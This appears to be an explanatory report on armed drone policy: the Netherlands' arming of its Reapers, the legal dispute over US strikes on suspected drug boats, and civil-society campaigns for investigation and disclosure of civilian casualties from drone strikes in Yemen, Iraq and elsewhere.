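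The Netherlands was about to receive unarmed Reapers that it could arm later. Zwijnenburg wanted the government to adopt a clear legal framework for using force on and outside the battlefield before arming them, and to explain what place remote warfare would have in the armed forces. He thought two Dutch reports were a good start, one by advisers on international law in 2013 and one by the committee that oversees the intelligence services in 2016. He also wrote an opinion piece, *Fear the Reaper*, for the *Clingendael Spectator*, a Dutch magazine on international affairs. Its subtitle translates as "who is giving direction to the drone debate?"

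### What the Dutch government decided

Parliament was already moving towards armed Reapers. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2023), a letter from the Dutch defence ministry to parliament, describes the steps. In November 2019 members asked the government to examine whether to change its original 2011 requirement, which did not include weapons. The ministry replied a few weeks after the *Trouw* article, setting out the operational advantages of arming the aircraft. Parliament later passed a motion in favour, and the government included the plan in its 2022 defence white paper.

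On 23 May 2023 the state secretary for defence, Christophe van der Maat, told parliament that the ministry would buy the munitions. He wrote that an unarmed Reaper that finds a target has to pass the data to another weapon system, and that the delay can make the armed forces lose the initiative and put troops at risk. An armed Reaper can watch for hours and then attack at once, which he presented as an advantage and PAX had criticised since 2011. The ministry chose Hellfire missiles and two types of 500-pound guided bomb, largely copying the French configuration to save money. It put the cost at between €100 million and €250 million but kept the number of munitions secret. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Netherlands was also buying four more Reapers, which doubled the fleet to eight.

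Hammelburg, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, then asked which legal rules would apply. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren answered on 22 June in Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023). She wrote that the same framework governs every weapon. Each operation needs a basis in international law, such as a UN mandate or an invitation from the host country. For each operation, commanders receive rules of engagement on when they may use force and a targeting directive on what they may attack. She confirmed that human rights law governs any use of force outside an armed conflict.

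Ollongren thus accepted the central premise of the 2018 report. She adopted no rules specific to drones, but Dvaladze and colleagues had not claimed that the law is different for drones. Zwijnenburg had asked where the government would draw its limits, and Ollongren did not say how far an armed conflict extends, what makes a threat imminent, or whether the Netherlands would ever kill a selected person outside a war. She did promise that the government's letters to parliament about planned missions would set out the legal framework and the risk of civilian casualties. Those letters inform parliament but do not give it the right of consent that PAX had asked for in 2014.

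Intimacies of Remote Warfare (2023), a research programme at Utrecht University, summarised reporting by the newspaper *NRC* that critics feared the government would drift from protecting troops to targeted killing. The programme's researchers wanted the ministry to get better at investigating civilian harm before it armed the aircraft, and called on parliament to hold a long debate first.

The ministry went ahead, but missed the third quarter of 2025, when Van der Maat had expected an initial armed capability. A Dutch Reaper first flew with weapons in August 2026, carrying practice munitions, according to ministry information relayed by Drimble's *Onbemenst vliegtuig MQ-9 Reaper vliegt vanaf vandaag met bewapening* (2026). Training flights with live weapons were to follow, and the ministry stressed that qualified personnel would always decide whether to fire, according to RTV NOF's *MQ-9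 Reaper klaar voor bewapening* (2026).

Demand for Reaper drones is growing. In June 2026 the Netherlands made its Reapers available to NATO to replace drones that the United States had withdrawn, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nederland wijst Reaper-drones toe aan NAVO ter vervanging VS* (2026). In September the Netherlands extended a Romania-based surveillance mission to the end of 2027, according to The Hague Insider's *The Netherlands extends MQ-9 Reaper mission in Romania until end of 2027* (2026).

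### American strikes on suspected drug traffickers

Dvaladze and colleagues warned in 2018 that American practice, if unchallenged, would set a precedent for other countries. In September 2025 the United States extended that practice and began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later the eastern Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. The same law applies whether a drone or a crewed aircraft carries out a strike. By 1 December 2026 the United States had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). A strike the day before had killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

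The Trump administration says that the cartels' drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack on the United States, and that the country is acting in self-defence and is in an armed conflict with them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote a classified opinion in summer 2025. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that its lawyers reasoned that the drugs are lawful military targets because their sale funds the cartels' side of the conflict. The officials said the opinion was also meant to protect military personnel from prosecution.

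Parts of this argument have some merit. Overdoses have killed far more Americans than al-Qaeda did, and many cartels are armed and well organised. American military lawyers have long held that a force may attack goods that sustain an enemy's war effort, as the United States did when it bombed oil that financed ISIS.

But each step is weaker than its counterpart in the case against al-Qaeda, which had attacked American cities. Just Security wrote that the main difficulty for the self-defence claim is whether shipping drugs, which is not in itself violent, can be an "armed attack" at all. The International Court of Justice has reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. An armed conflict with a non-state group also requires the group to be organised, armed and engaged in protracted violence against the state. In *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly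 Boat Strikes*, the Center for Constitutional Rights sees no plausible argument that any cartel meets this test against the United States.

Outside armed conflict, the test from the 2018 report applies. A man steering a boat full of cocaine is not about to kill anyone, and a navy that can track the boat can usually try to stop it. Even if there were an armed conflict, a right to destroy the cargo would not make the crew lawful targets, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

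The Office of Legal Counsel stretched that exception in a later memorandum on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* pointed out that the office was writing about the boat strikes when it counted "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation. Under that definition, a farmer who grows food for an army might also be a target. Writers at Just Security concluded that the United States had no legal basis under either body of law for attacking the drugs, the boats or the people aboard. Dvaladze and colleagues had structured their argument about Mamana Bibi in the same way.

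The administration has published short, edited videos and brief claims about who was on board, and outsiders cannot check whether a given boat carried drugs. The legal objections would stand even if every boat did, so the facts matter less here than they did in her case.

Just Security noted that the administration published its memorandum on Venezuela almost immediately but had not by then released the earlier opinion on the boat strikes. Rights groups have sued to obtain that opinion, as described in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. By mid-2026 human rights organisations were calling the strikes extrajudicial killings and other legal action was under way, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*.

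## Reporting civilian harm, 2016 to 2026

The lawsuits over the boat strikes seek the government's legal reasoning. PAX and its partners want governments to publish not only the legal basis for their drone strikes but also the policy basis, the facts of each strike, the results of investigations and a record of the casualties. Amnesty International's *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use*, the text of the September 2017 coalition statement that PAX endorsed, has the most detailed list. The 19 groups asked governments to be open about how they decide on strikes and who oversees them, and to break down casualty records by sex and age.

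The breakdown by sex and age helps people test a government's account. A ministry that reports only a number of dead "militants" can count every man among them as a fighter. If it also has to report that one was a woman of 70 and another a boy of 12, outsiders know which claims to question. Sex and age cannot prove that someone was a civilian, so the data cannot replace an investigation.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, has pointed out that people who call for transparency about drones rarely explain what they mean or what it would require of armed forces. This criticism partly applies to the 2017 statement, which names the subjects on which governments should be open but sets no deadline for publication and no standard of proof for deciding who was a civilian. Chatham House suggested that governments should try to give the age, identity and affiliation of their intended targets,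 while accepting that they will not always know, and should talk to organisations whose casualty figures differ from their own. It thought a binding European text would be stronger, but EU governments were more likely to accept guiding principles.

### From the right to life to a remedy

Dvaladze and colleagues set out a legal basis for the demands in 2018. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. It also requires a state to investigate promptly, independently and impartially once there is a "plausible indication" that its agents have killed someone, even if no one has complained. Failing to investigate is itself a violation. If the killing was unlawful, the state must prosecute those responsible.

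The state that fired the missile has a duty to disclose because it holds the critical evidence. Investigators need access to that evidence. Relatives need to know when, where and why a person died, or they cannot submit evidence or follow the inquiry. The public needs the legal policy and the findings to hold the government to account. Relatives can use their right to a remedy only if the state discloses this information. That right includes a complaint to a competent authority, recognition of the violation, a guarantee that it will not happen again, and fair compensation.

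The step from a duty to investigate to a duty to disclose is the easiest to dispute. Dvaladze and colleagues acknowledged that the human rights treaties do not specifically mention transparency, and derived it from the right to life and a "right to truth". A government could therefore accept that it must investigate but dispute how much it must publish. The argument also depends on human rights law applying abroad, which the United States denies. The law of war has its own rules on investigation, but those that Chatham House described concern alleged crimes, such as attacks aimed at civilians. Under those rules alone, a lawful strike that killed a bystander might not be investigated.

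### The Al-Qawli case

Shortly before 9 p.m. on 23 January 2013, a Hellfire missile hit a car in Yemen and killed Ali and Salim Al-Qawli. Ali's brother Mohammed told the researchers that the two men had been driving a taxi and had picked up two passengers without knowing they were affiliated with al-Qaeda. The Yemeni government first claimed that all seven casualties were al-Qaeda militants. A later investigation cleared Ali and Salim of any connection with their passengers, but the Obama administration refused to give Mohammed any information about the strike.

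If the 2018 report is right about the law, the deaths alone obliged the United States to investigate. An investigator with the crew's video and orders could have established whom the crew meant to kill, what they knew about the driver, and whether they could have waited until the passengers got out. In an armed conflict, those answers would help determine whether the crew had taken feasible precautions. Outside an armed conflict, the deaths of the two bystanders were unlawful under the report's interpretation of the law, whatever the passengers had done. The family should then have received the findings, an acknowledgement and compensation.

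In 2016 President Obama released an estimate of the civilians killed by American drone strikes. According to Dvaladze and colleagues, it did not identify the dead or give the location of each strike or the reason for it. Mohammed could not tell from the estimate whether the US government had counted Ali and Salim as civilians, as militants or not at all. Without locations, researchers could not match the government's strikes to their own lists, so they could not tell whether the totals differed because a strike was missing or because the two sides disagreed about who was a civilian. Nor could anyone judge whether a strike had been lawful without knowing the reason for it.

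Other Yemeni families received no more than the Al-Qawlis. In March 2017 a drone missile hit a vehicle carrying Hadi, 28, and his uncle Salem, 34, on their way home. Hadi's father, Ali Ahmed Abdulla Saleh, said the villagers had asked people to come and check that no terrorists were among them, but nobody would listen. That August a drone killed Ali Al Khadher, 19, and his friend Ali Haider, 17, who were guarding beehives. In December another strike killed Dhabia Al Taisi, 63, and her pregnant niece Hajra outside a house in Yakla. Ten months later nobody had investigated their deaths.

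Most of these accounts come from relatives and neighbours, and PAX chose them to show the victims' side, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often drones kill civilians. But a name, a date and a place are enough to suggest that someone died, and a government that recorded the strike is well placed to confirm or refute the other details.

Karim Khan, a Pakistani journalist who lost his brother and teenage son to a drone strike in 2009, tried to sue the CIA's station chief in Islamabad. Relatives of people killed in Somalia took legal action against the German and Dutch governments because those countries had hosted American bases involved in the strikes or supplied data for them. None of these relatives had obtained redress by the time of the 2018 report.

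A list of the dead would also omit psychological harm. Dvaladze and colleagues cited the researcher Radidja Nemar, who found that many Yemenis lived in constant fear of drones and that children had nightmares and wet their beds. To record such harm, a government would have to interview people who had never been hit by a strike.

### The national security objection

Governments answer that disclosure would help the enemy. The objection has some force, since publishing the reasons for a strike may expose an informant, an intercepted phone or a secret agreement with the host government. Dvaladze and colleagues accepted that security can justify secrecy where it is "strictly necessary", but not as a blanket defence. An agency may black out sensitive passages, provided that victims keep some usable rights.

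Chatham House distinguished political transparency, which means informing the public, from military transparency about operations. Some military analysts it cited argued that secrecy matters most before an attack and that armed forces can often release relevant information afterwards. A government's general legal policy is less sensitive than information about operations because it need not mention any particular one. Disclosure is harder when explaining the reason for a strike would reveal the source of the information behind it. The "strictly necessary" test is sensible for these cases, but it will achieve little if the agency that ordered the strike alone decides what is necessary.

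After talks with a group that included PAX, the Dutch defence ministry released details of all its strikes against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. The talks also led the government to add a paragraph on risks to civilians to its letters to parliament about missions. But the strike data contained nothing on civilian harm. A Dutch F-16 strike had killed four civilians in Mosul in 2015, and Chatham House reported that the ministry did not authorise the pilot to speak about it, even though it had affected him psychologically.

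### What the casualty totals can and cannot show

Without official records, the 2018 report relied on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's totals for American drone strikes. Dividing the Bureau's maximum count of civilian deaths by its maximum count of all deaths gives about 15 per cent, but this is not a civilian death rate, because the two maximums may come from different accounts of the same strike.

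Suppose one newspaper reports that a strike killed ten people, two of them civilians, while another reports six dead, five of them civilians. Dividing the maximum civilian deaths (five) by the maximum total deaths (ten) gives a civilian share of 50 per cent, but the first newspaper's figures give 20 per cent and the second's 83 per cent. With thousands of strikes, the error could go in either direction. A researcher would also need the minimums, and even then could calculate only a range.

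*Violent Skies* (Zwijnenburg and Jansen, 2020) quoted two estimates of civilian deaths from American strikes in Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted at least 329 confirmed strikes between 2002 and August 2019, and estimated that they had killed 174 to 225 civilians. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, had counted about 280 strikes and 115 to 149 civilian deaths. The two ranges do not overlap. Zwijnenburg and Jansen attributed the difference in the number of strikes to method. But New America counted about 15 per cent fewer strikes and a third fewer civilian deaths, so either the strikes it left out killed unusually many civilians or the two organisations also disagreed about who was a civilian. The US government could have settled much of this disagreement by publishing a list of strikes with the names of the dead.

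### Yemen, Ukraine, Syria and Iraq

By 2020 the United States was one of many drone users in Yemen. Zwijnenburg and Jansen collected reports and images of drones from news and social media, going back to 2002 in Yemen and 2014 in Ukraine. They identified 22 types from nine countries in Yemen and 23 from eight countries in eastern Ukraine, with at least six users in each war. Across the two wars, they counted at least 40 types from 12 countries, ranging from hobby quadcopters to the Reaper.

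These are counts of equipment, not of strikes or victims. The authors warned that public sources show only part of what happens, and they had no clear figures for how many drones each side flew in Ukraine. They cited 468 drone-related incidents there between 2014 and 2019, but these came from news articles and were not all attacks. A private aviation security firm counted 450 missiles and explosive drones fired since 2015 by the Houthis, the armed group that had taken Yemen's capital, but did not count the two separately.

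The study also showed that casualty records can miss the role of drones. In Yemen, crewed jets from the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out most of the reported air attacks, while large drones helped to find and mark their targets. In Ukraine, both sides used drones to locate enemy positions for other weapons. If an investigator records only the weapon that exploded, the record will not link the drone to those deaths. A useful record would also have to include how the attacker found the target, which is much harder to establish from the strike site than the type of weapon.

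PAX recommended that the United Nations set up a mechanism to monitor drone warfare and report on it regularly, modelled on the UN experts who had already documented drones in Libya and Yemen. In a PAX statement on the study, Zwijnenburg said, "The reality is far ahead of the necessary international regulation and norms". UN monitoring would help most where no government publishes its own records, though the monitors would still need access to the places attacked.

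After further studies of drones in Africa and, in 2022, Syria, PAX published *Between terror strikes and targeted killings* (2023), meant as an overview of drone use by all the armed forces and groups in Iraq. PAX reported that Turkey had become the main user of armed drones for extrajudicial killings there. It said Turkey had carried out dozens of strikes in or near populated areas in its campaign against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), hitting cars, houses and medical facilities and frequently killing civilians. PAX called on everyone responsible for strikes to account for them.

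Separate figures show how hard it is to quantify "frequently". *Civilian Casualties of Turkish Bombardments in Northern Iraq in 2022* (2023), by the peace organisation CPT working with an international coalition, documents 11 Turkish attacks that killed 18 to 20 civilians, six of them children, and injured 57 or 58. However, these figures cover every kind of bombardment, not only drone strikes.

It can be unclear whether a drone strike killed any civilians. On 24 August 2023 a drone killed four people in the village of Merg Mir, in northern Iraq. Airwars recorded that they were either four civilians or four PKK fighters, of whom two had medical roles. Even the second account would not make the strike lawful, because the law of war protects medical personnel who serve with an armed group. Several news outlets attributed the strike to Turkey, which had not accepted responsibility. Some observers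 regard one of the outlets that covered the strike as affiliated with the PKK.

Reuters found that Turkish air strikes or shelling hit at least eight medical facilities between 2018 and mid-2023. Turkey's defence ministry told Reuters, for *As Turkey intensifies war on Kurdish militants in Iraq, civilians are suffering*, that it had never targeted and "never would target civilian settlements", especially healthcare facilities. After one of the strikes, on a health centre in Skeiniya, the government said it had hit a PKK hideout, but did not name the place. Both accounts could be true if fighters were using a clinic, but outsiders cannot check this without the evidence behind the decision to strike.

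### When armed groups use drones

All the reporting PAX has asked of governments depends on a government knowing what it hit and having an institution that can publish it. Armed groups seldom have courts that a victim's family would trust, and they have little reason to record the civilians they kill. Some do publish videos of their attacks, but ISIS and the Houthis both chose which drone footage to show and used it as propaganda.

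Investigators also cannot rely on an armed group's claim that it carried out an attack. The Houthis claimed the September 2019 strike on Saudi Arabia's largest oil-processing plants, but Zwijnenburg and Jansen attributed it to Iran. The wreckage of an improvised drone may consist of ordinary commercial parts and a home-made munition, but investigators can sometimes trace a more elaborate aircraft to its supplier. UN experts examined the Houthis' Qasef-1, which closely resembles an Iranian model. Such evidence gives other governments a reason to question the state that provided the parts.

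Iraq falls between the two situations. PAX pointed out that some of the Iran-linked militias that fly armed drones are part of the state's security apparatus, and it asked the government to bring them under control. Baghdad therefore cannot reasonably treat their strikes as the work of outsiders. *Drone Warfare in Iraq* (2026), by the unarmed civilian protection organisation Nonviolent Peaceforce, describes armed groups living among the population, in alliances that do not divide neatly between Iran and its enemies. Rumours about a strike's intended target can then spread mistrust between neighbours.

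Local investigators in such places can still establish who died, where and when before anyone knows who sent the drone, and a government can use their casualty records to help survivors. The records may also prevent an armed group from denying that an attack took place, but they cannot compel the group to explain itself or pay compensation. If the attacker is not identified, the steps PAX set out in 2018 may go no further than recording the names of the dead.

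### The appeals to the First Committee

Campaigners have taken these demands to the First Committee since at least October 2016, when 44 groups backed Article 36's *UNGA First Committee joint civil society statement on armed drones* (2016). In 2017, 46 groups backed Article 36's statement of the same name. Article 36 noted both times that few states had raised the issue recently, although the Netherlands, Lebanon and Botswana had spoken in favour of regulating the use of armed drones. Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on drones* (2018), backed by 54 groups, opens with the words "I have not been told why" from Saleh al-Manthari, whose son had died in a strike in Yemen that March.

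PAX coordinated a new appeal in 2025 (PAX, 2025). On 17 October, Roos Boer of PAX delivered the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (PAX, 2025) on behalf of 19 organisations. The organisations asked states to investigate all civilian harm from drones transparently and give victims access to justice. They also called for talks to produce "clear, robust, and binding international standards", a more explicit demand for binding rules than PAX had made in 2018.

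On 15 October 2026 Caitlin Travers of Article 36 spoke for 85 organisations and coalitions, including Amnesty International and Drone Wars UK. Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026) cites the UN Secretary-General's finding that drone attacks rose by about 4,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and a Human Rights Watch report that drone attacks had killed more than 1,200 people in Haiti in ten months. A UN commission of inquiry had found that drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity, which shows that outside investigators can reach legal conclusions without waiting for the attacker to publish its files.

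The 85 groups asked states to "track and publish data on civilian harm" and to ensure access to justice and reparations. Their appeal was more specific about data than the 2025 text, but it did not separately demand investigations or ask for figures by sex and age. The groups again called for an inclusive process to develop new standards, this time without the word "binding". They also wanted states to keep armed drones out of law enforcement and away from private security companies, and to move urgently to legal negotiations on autonomous weapons.

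Governments have done little in response. In 2025 PAX and its partners welcomed a "core group" of states that had called for dedicated talks on armed drones at the 2024 First Committee, but in 2026 campaigners were still asking for a process to begin. Governments have made more progress on autonomous weapons, though rules for those would not require them to report whom their remotely piloted drones had killed. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, with two years to draft a text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.
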